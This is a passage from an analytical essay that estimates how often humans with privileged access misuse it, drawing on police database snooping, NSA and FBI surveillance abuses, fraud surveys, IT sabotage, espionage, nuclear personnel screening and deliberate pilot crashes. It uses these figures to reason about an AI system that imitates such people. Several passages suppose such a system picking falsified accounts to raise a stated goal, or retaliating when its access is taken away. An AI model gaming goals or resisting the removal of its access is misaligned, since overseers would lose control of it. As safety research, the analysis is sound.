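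Requiring officers to state a reason for each search prevents less misuse than one would hope. Licence-plate readers are roadside cameras that photograph passing cars and store where and when each one was seen, so an officer can follow a person's movements from a desk. In 2024 The Wichita Eagle reported that the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, had searched for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's 64 times over about four months. The system required a reason for each search, and he entered reasons such as drug investigations and a missing child. State regulators took away his police certification. In November 2025, state investigators in Georgia arrested the police chief of Braselton on charges that he had used such cameras to stalk and harass people. In a small force, the chief is usually the person who would review officers' searches, so supervisor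 review is unlikely to catch the chief's own misuse.

Automatic monitoring should catch more misuse. Since January 2025 the Dutch police have been introducing software that scans their logs for unusual searches, although by March 2026 it didn't cover every system. The software may catch an officer who makes 2,954 checks off duty, but a single search for a neighbour during a shift will look like ordinary work.

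Weak penalties make the problem worse, since colleagues have less reason to report misuse that nobody will punish. Denver's independent police monitor found that most of the 25 officers punished for database misuse over ten years received at most a reprimand. Prosecutions are rare, though the Associated Press mentioned a Georgia officer charged in 2016 with taking a bribe to check whether a woman was an undercover officer. In 2021, the Supreme Court overturned his conviction under the federal computer-crime law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that the law doesn't cover people who misuse information they are entitled to look up. Bribery and stalking are still crimes, and other laws protect drivers' records, but prosecutors can no longer use the most obvious federal charge against officers who snoop through authorised access.

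### Mistakes and abuse at intelligence agencies

The US National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications on a vast scale. In September 2013 its inspector general, George Ellard, wrote to Senator Charles Grassley that the agency had proven twelve cases of deliberate misuse since the start of 2003. Many of the cases involved lovers or spouses, and staff reportedly called such misuse LOVEINT, after official terms such as SIGINT (signals intelligence).

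One woman found a foreign telephone number in her husband's phone, suspected an affair and put the number under surveillance, which captured her husband's calls. A man at an overseas site listened to the calls of foreign women for about five years. He targeted nine telephone numbers before one of the women, who was sleeping with him, grew suspicious and told a colleague. Another man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system, and said he had wanted to practise. An audit caught him four days after the search.

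Twelve cases in over ten years is a tiny number for an agency with tens of thousands of employees. Several came to light only because employees confessed before or during lie-detector tests, in some cases years after the event. The audits had missed these cases, which suggests that they missed others too. Most organisations don't give their staff lie-detector tests, so they can't find cases this way.

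The NSA also makes a lot of mistakes. An internal audit, leaked by Edward Snowden and published by The Washington Post in August 2013, counted 2,776 rule breaches in a single year at the agency's Washington-area sites, most of them unintentional. In an earlier incident, a programming error confused Washington's area code, 202, with Egypt's country code, 20, and the agency intercepted a large number of calls from Washington. If both counts are taken at face value, breaches outnumbered proven deliberate abuse by about 2,500 to one.

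Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, which inevitably includes some messages to and from Americans. FBI staff may search the collection for an American only if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A court opinion that the government released in May 2023 revealed more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules. Among them were searches for people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, and one batch search for about 19,000 donors to a candidate for Congress.

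One decision to run a batch can produce thousands of searches, so the 278,000 total doesn't show how many times employees chose to spy on an enemy or an ex. FBI systems had also been including the foreign-intelligence data in searches by default, so an employee could break the rule without meaning to search that data. The FBI changed the default, required lawyers to approve large batches and retrained its staff. Its auditors then reported that the share of searches that followed the rules had risen from 82 to 96 per cent. Much of that improvement probably came from better software and clearer instructions rather than better character.

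The errors matter to someone who plans to copy humans, though they are a distraction when judging whether humans are trustworthy, because the harm rate includes harm that nobody intended. A system that imitated FBI staff would reproduce their misunderstandings along with their honesty. A quantilizer is less likely to select mistakes than theft or blackmail, because mistakes are less likely to advance a stated goal. The search of 19,000 donors is a reason not to rely on this, since an analyst might run such a search to be thorough.

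### Snooping inside technology companies

Companies rarely publish figures on employees who spy on customers, but a few figures have become public. *An Ugly Truth* (2021), by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reports that Facebook fired 52 employees for misusing user data between January 2014 and August 2015. Many were men looking up women they were interested in. More than 16,000 employees had access to such data, so about 0.3 per cent were fired for misusing it in 20 months, or 0.2 per cent a year. That is a quarter of the proven rate in Minnesota, though the two organisations looked for misuse in different ways and the Facebook figure counts only employees who were caught and fired.

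Ring, Amazon's home security camera company, had weaker checks. According to a 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, Ring had at one time given every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine access to every customer's videos, whether or not they needed it for their work. Over the summer of 2017, one employee watched thousands of recordings belonging to at least 81 women, picking out cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". When a colleague reported him, her supervisor replied that it was normal for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not take the report seriously until noticing that the man was watching only "pretty girls".

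Ring fired the man and agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle the case. The commission found that before February 2019 the company lacked basic means of detecting this kind of viewing, so it didn't know how often it had happened. A tally of public cases would show one offender at Ring, and he would be included because a colleague happened to notice and then persisted.

### Why people look

Curiosity and personal relationships are common motives in these records, across countries and kinds of organisation. EFF, an American digital-rights group, has documented California officers using the state's police database to screen people they had met through online dating. In Colorado, a town marshal whose girlfriend was seeing a man with a white pickup truck asked colleagues to run the plates of every white pickup they saw. A Miami-Dade officer looked up LeBron James, Dwyane Wade and the governor of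 Florida, among many others, and told investigators it was "just a lapse in judgment", according to iNFOnews' *A look at police abuse of confidential databases nationwide*.

The simplest explanation is that information about most people is useless to the person who could look it up. An officer can read millions of people's records but gains much only by looking up a former partner, a rival, a neighbour in a dispute or someone famous. The search takes a few seconds of typing, and the searcher never sees the victim's reaction. In Becker's terms, the expected punishment is small and a quick look causes little guilt, so even mild curiosity can be enough. Guinote's view that power makes people act on passing feelings also fits, since jealousy is rarely a lasting trait. The NSA man who searched for a former girlfriend on his first day fits theories in which people change as soon as they get power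 better than he fits Kipnis's gradual decline, though this is only one case.

The way cases come to light exaggerates this pattern. A woman whose former boyfriend turns up at her new address may suspect how he found it and complain, but a stranger whose record an officer read out of boredom, or sold, will probably never know. A Michigan State Police dispatcher sold personal information from a police database to attorneys from the late 1990s until 2008. Money may therefore be a more common motive than the known cases indicate. Still, victims' complaints can't be the whole explanation, because the NSA cases that emerged without one, through lie-detector tests and audits, also involved partners.

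Some of the searches were more worrying because they appeared to target people who held police and other officials to account. Two Miami-Dade officers ran checks on a journalist after he aired unflattering stories about their department. Donna Watts, a Florida highway trooper, stopped a Miami police officer for speeding in 2011 and later accused dozens of officers of looking up her records. She also described prank calls, threatening posts on police websites and unfamiliar cars idling near her home. Deb Roschen, a county commissioner in Minnesota, alleged that officials had searched for her and her family in retaliation for her questions about county spending, but an appeals court rejected her suit because she had not shown that the searches were improper. Someone with much wider access to data could use it to weaken the remaining checks on their power.

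Most of this snooping would be useless to a system with an ordinary goal. A quantilizer that ranked police actions by crimes solved would probably discard most searches for ex-girlfriends. It might keep misuse that makes results look better. For example, a Texas highway patrolman used police databases to invent traffic tickets so that he would seem to have made more stops. The records contain far fewer cases like this than cases of jealous lovers, but a quantilizer set to maximise traffic stops would rank the patrolman's method near the top.

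## Fraud, theft and sabotage by insiders

Employees who steal money, sell secrets or wrect their employer's servers do far more damage than those who look up a former partner. It is still hard to establish how often they do these things. A company that loses a million dollars has a reason to investigate, but it also has reasons to keep quiet, and hardly anyone counts the employees who could have done the same and didn't.

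### Why a share of breaches is not a rate

The telecoms company Verizon publishes an annual analysis of data breaches, based on cases from almost a hundred contributors such as police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. One category, privilege misuse, consists mainly of breaches in which employees deliberately misuse the access their employer gave them. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that this category made up 8 per cent of breaches in the 2024 edition, 7 per cent in the 2025 edition and 3 per cent in the 2026 edition.

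The counts in Verizon's 2024, 2025 and 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Reports* suggest that employees had not become more than twice as trustworthy, though it would be easy to conclude that they had.

| Edition | Misuse breaches | All breaches | Misuse as a share of breaches | Misuse incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 854 | 10,626 | 8.0% | 897 |
| 2025 | 757 | 12,195 | 6.2% | 825 |
| 2026 | 766 | 22,624 | 3.4% | 1,141 |

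The number of misuse breaches fell by only 10 per cent between the 2024 and 2026 editions, while the total number of breaches more than doubled. If insiders had caused 854 breaches in the 2026 edition, as they did in the 2024 edition, their share would still have dropped to 3.8 per cent. So about nine tenths of the fall in their share came from growth in other kinds of breach, mostly attacks by outsiders.

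If insiders cause *I* breaches and everyone else causes *O*, the insiders' share is

*I* / (*I* + *O*).

The base rate, for *N* people who had access over *t* years, is

*I* / (*N* × *t*).

Insiders' share of breaches depends on how active outside hackers were, which has nothing to do with whether employees are honest. Calculating the base rate requires the number of employees, *N*, and Verizon doesn't have that count for the organisations in its data, let alone for those that had no breach.

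The trend reverses if one counts incidents instead of breaches. Verizon defines an incident as any event that compromises information or a system, and a breach as an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised person. Misuse incidents rose by 27 per cent over the three editions, and their share of all incidents rose from 2.9 to about 3.7 per cent. That increase isn't evidence of worse employees either. A large share of all incidents are outsiders' attempts to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic, and Verizon's count of these attempts fell from 16,843 to 5,514.

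The raw counts of misuse also don't measure the same thing each year. In Verizon's 2025 report, money was a motive in 89 per cent of misuse breaches and convenience in 2 per cent. A year later, convenience was a motive in 60 per cent and money in 33 per cent. Verizon's example of convenience is an employee who emails company data to a personal account to work from home. If the percentages hold for all misuse breaches, those with a financial motive fell from about 670 to about 250, although the total barely changed. Some of that fall could be a real improvement, but Verizon warns that its contributors change from year to year and differ in how well they detect malicious insiders.

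In the 2026 edition, ordinary users were responsible for 54 per cent of the misuse breaches for which Verizon knew the culprit's job. Developers, system administrators and managers were among the rest. Ordinary users are far more numerous, so each privileged employee could still be more likely to offend. For example, if a tenth of a company's staff had privileged jobs and committed 46 per cent of the misuse, each of them would be nearly eight times as likely to offend as an ordinary user. The real ratio is unknown because the percentages are based on only 89 cases and there is no count of staff.

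The same edition does give one figure with a proper denominator. Across almost 270,000 work computers, about 1 employee in 500 opened extremist, violent or exploitative material that someone could use to blackmail them. This measures how many employees could be blackmailed, not how many would harm their employer.

### How losses grow with authority

For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members to describe the largest insider fraud each had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 10,276 responses and could use 2,402 of them, from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, and a fifth of the cases cost at least $1 million. A typical fraud went on for 12 months before anyone detected it.

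| Position | Share of cases | Lower quartile of losses | Median loss | Upper quartile of losses | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | $10,000 | $52,000 | $305,000 | $890,000 |
| Manager | 41% | $30,000 | $125,000 | $564,000 | $1,183,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | $96,000 | $475,000 | $3,200,000 | $4,198,000 |

Owners and executives caused median losses more than nine times those of employees. (ACFE's headline figure for employees is $50,000, slightly below the figure in its detailed table.) This may be because executives behave worse or just because they have access to more.

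Losses from fraud by executives are 9.6 times those from fraud by employees at the lower quartile, 9.1 times at the median and 10.5 times at the upper quartile. The ratios would be similar like this if executives controlled about ten times as much money as employees and dishonest people in both groups took the same fraction of it. Greater access to money could thus explain the whole gap without any difference in character. The pattern doesn't prove this, because executives who controlled only five times as much and took twice the fraction would produce the same numbers.

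Part of the gap comes from how ACFE measures losses. When someone falsifies a company's accounts, the recorded loss is the full amount of the misstatement, not what the culprit gained. This type of fraud has a median loss of $1 million and occurred in 20 per cent of cases from executive and upper-management departments, but only 6 per cent of all cases.

The shares in the table don't show how often executives offend, because ACFE doesn't say how many people hold each rank. Assuming plausible figures of 2 owners or executives and 86 ordinary employees in every 100 staff, the shares imply that an owner or executive is about 17 times as likely as an ordinary employee to appear in the data.

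That ratio is almost certainly too high, because each examiner described only their largest case. If an examiner had ten cases, one by an executive and nine by employees, and losses roughly followed the distributions in the table, the executive's case would be the largest about 30 per cent of the time, not 10 per cent. Correcting for this would cut the ratio from 17 to about 4. The correction would be bigger for the 29 per cent of examiners who had investigated more than 20 cases in two years, and smaller for the 41 per cent who had investigated five or fewer. Executives may well commit fraud more often per head, but these data are not enough to show it.

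Even if people at the top do commit fraud more often, weaker checks could be the reason. According to ACFE, organisations dismissed 75 per cent of employees who committed fraud but only 52 per cent of owners and executives who did. They imposed no punishment on 12 per cent of these owners and executives, compared with 2 per cent of the employees. This is partly because a company's owner is hard to dismiss. Still, people at the top have more to gain from fraud and less to fear, and in Becker's model either is enough to increase offending, even among people who are no less honest than others. Rank also tends to come with age and long service, and the median loss rises from $50,000 for people in their first year with an organisation to $200,000 for those who have stayed more than ten years.

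Losses also tend to be larger when more people are involved. Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, compared with $324,000 for those by three or more. Many organisations split a task between two people so that neither can steal alone. A thief then has to recruit a colleague, who might refuse or report them. Someone with full access to every system would not need an accomplice, and could commit alone a fraud that now takes several people.

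Hiring only people with clean records would not have prevented most of these frauds. Of the culprits, 88 per cent had never been charged with fraud, and 85 per cent had no known history of being punished for it at work. Background checks may still be useful, because the data can't include frauds that rejected applicants might have committed. But a clean record is weak evidence of what someone will do with access to the accounts.

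Falsified accounts are the most worrying item in the survey for a quantilizer. They make up only 6 per cent of cases, but a system told to raise reported profit would rank them near the top. The culprits had faced excessive pressure to perform from inside the organisation in 16 per cent of these frauds, compared with 5 per cent of all cases. Here, a strong push towards a stated goal seems to go with the behaviour that the people who set the goal would least want.

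### Sabotage by technical staff

System administrators are probably the closest existing match for an AI system with broad access, since they can often read, change or delete almost anything on a network. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005), by the US Secret Service and the CERT security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, examined 49 cases of insider sabotage in American banking, telecoms, government and other critical sectors between 1996 and 2002. In all 49, the insider's main aim was to damage the organisation or harm a particular person. Of the insiders, 38 per cent were system administrators, and 86 per cent held technical jobs of some kind.

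The most expensive case that the researchers describe in detail began when a defence manufacturer reduced the role of the administrator who had built its network. He moved the software that ran the company's production onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into handing over the only backup. After the company fired him for abusing his co-workers, code he had planted earlier deleted the software. The damage came to more than $10 million, and about 80 people lost their jobs.

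Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the cases. A specific event set off the attack in 92 per cent, most often a dismissal, a dispute with an employer, or a demotion or transfer. By the time of the attack, 59 per cent of the saboteurs no longer worked for the organisation, and only 43 per cent still had permission to use its systems. Many got in through accounts that nobody had closed or that they had secretly created. Beforehand, 62 per cent had made plans to harm the organisation.

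Fear of punishment had little effect on these people. Keeney and colleagues report that 85 per cent did not consider how severe the consequences could be, although prosecutors later charged 90 per cent of them. Becker's model fits an embezzler who hides transactions for a year much better than it fits an administrator who has just lost his job and wants to hurt somebody. Removing the threat of punishment might therefore make the imagined demonstrator much more likely to steal, but have less effect on sabotage.

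The demonstrator would also lack the most common trigger for these attacks, because nobody could dismiss the demonstrator. But an attempt to take away their access would resemble the demotions and dismissals that preceded most of these attacks, and the demonstrator would have far more power to retaliate than a former employee whose password was never revoked.

Before the attack, 80 per cent of the saboteurs had worried someone with their behaviour, for example by arguing with colleagues or failing to turn up. In 31 per cent of cases, another person knew something about the plan. Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, re-examined 30 of the 49 cases and found that every saboteur in them had a personal predisposition, such as a history of breaking rules or bullying, and an expectation that the employer had not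 met.

Neither study compared the saboteurs with similar employees who did not commit sabotage. Many people argue with colleagues, arrive late or feel cheated out of a promotion. Investigators who already know how a case ended will also see early signs more easily. Moore and colleagues chose their 30 cases because the files contained enough information, and they caution against generalising confidently from such comparisons.

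Sabotage is so rare that warning signs can't identify a saboteur, though they may be a good reason to talk to an unhappy employee. If 38 per cent of the 49 saboteurs were system administrators, that is about 18 people in seven years, or 2.6 a year. The United States had about 230,000 network and system administrators at the time, so the rate of known sabotage was about 1 in 90,000 per year. Suppose that 5 per cent of all administrators show the warning signs in a given year, and that 80 per cent of the saboteurs do. Employers who watched every administrator with the signs would then watch about 5,600 people for each saboteur.

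The rate of 1 in 90,000 is a minimum. The researchers counted only cases they found in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and they covered only some sectors of the economy, while the 230,000 administrators worked in all of them. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat Incidents Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019) likewise warns that CERT's later collection of cases covers only insiders who were detected, mostly those who ended up in court.

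### Recent prosecutions

Later cases closely follow the pattern of grievance and dismissal. In August 2025, a federal judge in Ohio sentenced Davis Lu, a software developer, to four years in prison for sabotaging his employer's network. According to the US Justice Department, a 2018 reorganisation had reduced his responsibilities and access. He then planted code that would lock out other users if the company disabled his account. When the company disabled it in 2019, thousands of employees around the world lost access. The company put its losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

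In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Virginia charged twin brothers who had worked for a company that hosted data for US government agencies. The indictment alleges that one brother deleted about 96 databases containing government information on the day in February when the company fired them both. Both had pleaded guilty ten years earlier to crimes that included hacking the State Department. If the allegations are true, the company employed someone with a criminal record who then offended again. Similarly, 4 per cent of culprits in the fraud survey already had a fraud conviction.

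In another case that month, Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on American companies, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment to release it. Both men had worked for firms that help companies respond to cyberattacks, and neither acted out of a grievance. The Justice Department said one victim had paid about $1.2 million. The victims were other companies, so the men misused their professional skill more than access an employer had granted. The case is still relevant to an AI system, which would have both the skill and the access.

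Breached.company's *The Year Cybersecurity Insiders Became Cybercriminals* lists the guilty pleas, and its full title also calls 2025 an "unprecedented insider threat epidemic". Memorable cases can't support that claim, and Verizon's shares can't support the opposite one, because neither shows what fraction of insiders commit these crimes. The United States has millions of technical workers, so even if only one in 100,000 did something like this each year, there would be dozens of cases.

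### Spies among people with security clearances

Espionage is one of the few serious insider crimes for which governments have published counts of both offenders and people in a position to offend. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*, Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for the US Defense Department, lists 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. The Director of National Intelligence reported that about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in October 2015. Dividing the yearly average by that number gives roughly 1 known spy per 1.4 million cleared people per year.

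The number of cleared people has varied a good deal, but this hardly changes the result. Even if it had averaged only two million since 1947, the rate would be about 1 in 660,000 a year. The true rate for cleared staff is a little lower, because some of the 209 had no clearance.

Undetected spies are a much bigger source of error. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for 22 years before his arrest in 2001, and he worked in counterintelligence, the part of the bureau that looks for spies. Nobody knows what proportion of spies are caught, but if it were only one in ten, the rate would be 1 in 140,000.

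These figures are low for reasons that have little to do with human nature in general. The government investigates people before it clears them, and a spy faces decades in prison. A would-be spy needs a foreign buyer, and contacting one is dangerous. Most cleared people have access to few secrets that a foreign government would pay for. The imagined demonstrator would have much more to sell and nobody to fear, so a rate of one in a million is a poor guide to how that person would behave.

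### A rate per person per year

No source gives an annual rate of serious insider crime for people with privileged access. The best available estimate combines several rough ones, all with known faults.

The FBI estimated that American police made about 13,500 arrests in 2019 for embezzlement, the theft of money or property that an employer has entrusted to someone. About 157 million people had jobs that year, so there was about 1 arrest per 12,000 workers. An arrest isn't a conviction, and many of these cases will have involved small sums. But ACFE found that organisations referred only 54 per cent of frauds to the police. If the same share applied to embezzlement and every referral led to an arrest, there would have been about 1 detected offence per 6,000 workers.

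Surveys of companies give a higher figure. Carnegie Mellon University's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) charts the share of organisations that had an insider incident, using surveys from 2004 to 2018. It varied between 34 and 55 per cent. If each of *n* employees causes an incident at an annual rate *r*, independently of the others, the chance that an organisation has at least one in a year is

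1 − e^(−*nr*).

Setting this to 45 per cent gives *nr* = 0.6. For an organisation of 1,000 people, *r* is then 0.0006, or about 1 in 1,700. For an organisation of 10,000, it would be about 1 in 17,000, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of the organisations that replied. Many incidents would also cause far less than serious damage.

The highest estimate of the number of frauds starts from the opinion of ACFE's members that organisations lose 5 per cent of their revenue to fraud. ACFE applies this to world economic output and gets more than $5.5 trillion a year. Dividing by the average loss in its survey, $1.457 million, gives 3.8 million frauds a year, or about 1 for every 900 of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the average fraud were a tenth as large as in the survey, there would be ten times as many. But the 5 per cent is a guess by people who spend their careers looking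 at fraud, and it could easily be several times too high.

| Basis | Annual rate per person | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Known spies among cleared people | 1 in 1.4 million | Misses undetected spies; covers one rare crime |
| Known sabotage by system administrators | 1 in 90,000 | Counts only public cases in some sectors |
| Embezzlement arrests | 1 in 12,000 | Includes small thefts; misses unreported ones |
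| Surveys of organisations, assuming 1,000 staff each | 1 in 1,700 | Includes minor incidents; size is assumed |
| Examiners' estimate of total fraud | 1 in 900 | Rests on an opinion about lost revenue |

A reasonable central estimate is that 1 person in 10,000 commits a serious, deliberate offence against their organisation each year, with a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The lower end is close to the rate of known saboteurs, which must be too low, and the upper end is close to estimates that include minor incidents or rest on opinion. The range covers fraud, theft and sabotage combined, so the much lower rate for espionage doesn't contradict it. The central estimate is about a twentieth of the annual rate at which Facebook fired people for snooping. That seems plausible because these offences are harder to excuse and more likely to lead to prison.

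Losses of a million dollars or more must be rarer. They made up a fifth of ACFE's cases, but those cases were the largest each examiner had seen, so such losses probably make up well under a fifth of all frauds. At the central estimate, fewer than 1 person in 50,000 would cause a loss that large each year.

An annual rate can also make people look safer than they are over a long period. At 1 in 10,000 per year, and assuming nobody offends twice, about 1 person in 250 would commit a serious offence during a 40-year career. The range is from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 25. A designer who picked a single employee to imitate would face roughly those odds of picking an offender, even though the employee would probably have a clean record at the time.

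These rates describe mostly ordinary workers, many of whom control very little. People with more authority would cause more expected harm even if they were no more likely to offend. Expected harm depends on the mean loss rather than the median, and a few enormous frauds can dominate the mean. In ACFE's data the mean loss is about $890,000 for employees and $4.2 million for owners and executives, a ratio of 4.7, compared with 9 for the medians. At 1 offence per 10,000 people per year, the expected annual loss is $89 per employee and $420 per executive. Both amounts are probably too high, since they come from examiners' largest cases, but they are small enough to explain why organisations can afford to trust people with their money. At the same rate of offending, the expected loss would be much higher for someone who could empty every account in a large bank.

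## People entrusted with the means to kill many

The worst thing an AI system with broad access could do is kill a large number of people. Jobs in which one person might be able to kill many provide better evidence of how often a human in the AI's place would do that than rates of fraud or sabotage do. These jobs are handling nuclear weapons, flying airliners, treating patients and working with dangerous germs. Such killings are so rare that most estimates depend on a handful of cases. In several of these jobs, other people or locked systems also made such killings harder.

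### Who loses nuclear duties, and why

The US military certifies people for nuclear duties through its Personnel Reliability Program. Candidates go through a background investigation, a check of their medical and personnel files, and an interview. Supervisors keep watching those who pass. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) gives the programme's size and removals for each year from 1975 to 1990. The yearly figures add up to about 66,000 removals over 1.65 million person-years, where one person-year is one person in the job for one year. That is 4 per cent a year, with a low of 2.6 per cent and a high of 5 per cent.

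Drug abuse accounted for 30 per cent of removals and alcohol for about a tenth. Another fifth were for mental, physical or character traits that made someone unreliable, and the rest were for negligence, poor attitude, or crimes and contempt for authority. The removal rate depends on what the military tests for. Abrams attributes most of the rate's fall in the 1980s to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy that began in 1981. By 1988, drugs and alcohol together made up 17 per cent of removals, according to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy, 1989).

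The 1,900 removals in 1990 don't show how many unstable people were in the nuclear force at any one time, though Abrams concluded from them that there were at least 1,900. The people removed were those the programme had caught, some only for a bad attitude, and the number it missed could be larger or smaller than 1,900.

Everyone removed had earlier passed the screening. If the risk stayed at 4 per cent a year, about 18 per cent of a newly certified group would lose their certification within five years. The programme still depends on continued monitoring. ClearanceJobs (2025) describes suspensions of up to three months, which officials can extend to a year, and a rule that a more senior official must approve each permanent removal. Nobody would suspend the imagined demonstrator, so even a carefully chosen one could become unfit and keep their access.

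Some certified people committed murder. Abrams describes the Bangor submarine base in Washington State, which had 1,024 certified staff. Within seven months in 1989 and 1990, two missile technicians from its submarines killed five people. The navy reviewed the first man's records and reportedly found no problem with his screening. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the second man's peers knew he drank heavily, carried an unauthorised handgun and talked about having no problem killing anyone, but that this never reached the officials responsible. A Pentagon official told the auditors that reports from peers rarely alerted supervisors to anything. Abrams chose Bangor because of these killings, so two in 1,024 can't be taken as the rate for nuclear staff in general.

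IBTimes UK's *Britain's Nuclear Deterrent Rocked by Drug Scandal* reports that 175 British submariners tested positive for drugs between 2018 and 2024, but not how many people served or how many tests the navy ran, so the rate cannot be calculated. Hansard records a minister telling Parliament in 1985 that Britain kept no central count of staff removed from nuclear tasks. The American programme has shrunk a great deal. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counts 10,603 certified people at the end of 2016, plus 36,464 Air Force security staff under a separate scheme.

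### What a record of zero launches can show

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Elise Rowan, writing in *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), knew of no close calls of that kind either. She quoted a former Air Force chief of staff who called the chance of an unauthorised missile launch "as close to zero as anything I can imagine".

Statistics supports a weaker claim. If an event has probability *r* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance of seeing none at all is

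(1 − *r*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*nr*).

This falls to 5 per cent when *nr* is about 3. So if there are zero events in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* before the clean record became surprising. For the 1.65 million person-years in Abrams's figures, that limit is 1 in 550,000 per person per year. With 100,000 people in the programme, that rate would mean an unauthorised launch about every five and a half years, so the record of those 16 years alone is less reassuring than it sounds.

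Even that limit doesn't apply to how many people would launch a missile if they could. Abrams explains that after an authorisation code arrived, four officers in two separate control centres still had to decide individually to fire the land-based missiles. The imagined demonstrator could act alone. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1 in 1,000 certified people each year would fire if they could do it alone, and that all of them worked in groups of four at launch controls. If their intentions were independent, the chance that all four people in a given group were willing would be 1 in a trillion, and the chance of even one launch in the whole period would be less than one in a million. We would therefore expect a clean record whether 1 officer in 1,000 was willing or 1 in a billion.

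The military applies the same principle to anyone who works near a nuclear weapon. *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (U.S. Air Force, 2013) sets out the two-person rule, which is meant to stop a person acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised act on the weapon. Both people must be certified and know the task well enough to spot a wrong act promptly. The Air Force treats it as a violation if someone alone has the opportunity to tamper, even if they don't.

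Two-person rules have limits. People can recruit one another, as they do in fraud, so their intentions are not really independent. Abrams notes that a submarine's captain and several officers could at that time physically launch its missiles without permission from their superiors. No crew did, which is better evidence of restraint than the record for land-based missiles, although a launch still took several people. A second person also gives less protection when both make the same mistake. Rowan recounts that in 2007 Air Force crews unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States, and the weapons went unguarded for 36 hours.

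There is also some evidence of good judgement. Rowan points out that in every close call so far, including dozens of false warnings, people held back from launching, sometimes against protocol. But those people had nothing to gain from a nuclear war, and the examples are subject to survivorship bias, because if one of them had launched, there might be nobody left to study the record.

### Pilots who crash on purpose

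Airline pilots are a better test because one pilot can kill many people alone. Jenkins and Butterworth (2023) documented six airline crashes that pilots caused deliberately in more than a billion flights over 40 years, or about 1 in 170 million flights. If each flight had two pilots and each pilot flew 300 times a year, a billion flights would amount to about 6.7 million pilot-years, or about one deliberate crash per 1.1 million pilot-years.

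The number of crashes that pilots caused deliberately is uncertain. Egypt has always rejected the finding that a co-pilot brought down EgyptAir Flight 990 in 1999, and Indonesian investigators reached no conclusion about a SilkAir crash in 1997. Smithsonian magazine's *Suicide by Airplane* notes that Malaysian police raised the possibility of a suicidal pilot after Flight 370 disappeared in 2014. Intersec's *Pilot Mass-Murder Suicides* reports that unnamed Western officials suspected a crew member after a China Eastern crash in 2022. It also reports 601 million flights between 2004 and June 2022. Two crashes in that period are widely accepted as deliberate, or about 1 in 300 million flights. Including Flight 370 and the China Eastern crash would double that rate.

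The best-documented case is Germanwings Flight 9525. In March 2015 the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators concluded that he had probably been suffering from a psychotic depressive episode for months. Medical screening relied heavily on what he chose to disclose, and he hid his illness from his employer because he risked losing his licence and income. Several doctors had treated him, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash, but none of them told the airline or the regulator.

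Airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors to stop hijackers, but on this flight the door also kept out the one person who might have saved the plane. European regulators then recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. A year later they let airlines decide, and the main German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. Regulators also expanded psychological support and encouraged pilots to come forward without fear of losing their jobs, according to Insurance Journal (2022). *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* calls for doctors to be better trained to spot suicidal pilots, but accepts that doctors will never prevent every such crash.

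A colleague in the cockpit does help. When a captain deliberately crashed a Japan Air Lines flight at Tokyo in 1982, his crew struggled with him, and 150 of the 174 people on board survived. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot in the cockpit of an Alaska Airlines regional flight tried to disable the engines, and the crew stopped him. Nobody died, and because the plane didn't crash, a count of crashes leaves that attempt out. More pilots must therefore try to bring down a plane than succeed, though nobody knows how many more.

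Like the vengeful system administrators, a pilot who expects to die is hardly deterred by the threat of prison, so the other pilot is a much more important check.

Still, the figures on how rarely despair turns into mass murder are encouraging. *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster* cites a survey in which 4.1 per cent of airline pilots had thought within the past two weeks about self-harm or being better off dead. If that share held throughout the 40 years, pilots with such thoughts accounted for about 270,000 pilot-years and at most six deliberate crashes, or at most about one crash per 46,000 pilot-years.

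Private flying shows a similar pattern. *Copycats in Pilot Aircraft-Assisted Suicides after the Germanwings Incident* describes nine American pilots who killed themselves by crashing. Only one passenger died with them, partly because people often fly small planes alone. Six of the nine had told someone what they intended. As at Bangor and Germanwings, the people who could have acted in time were those who knew the pilot, and an imagined demonstrator with no colleagues or doctor would have nobody to do this.

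Screening shouldn't get all the credit for the low rate of murder-suicide among airline pilots, because the rate among ordinary people is roughly the same. *On doctors' accountability and flight deck safety* cites a Swiss figure for 2001 of 1 murder-suicide per million people. The crimes differ, though, since most of those killers attack relatives rather than strangers.

### Clinicians who kill patients

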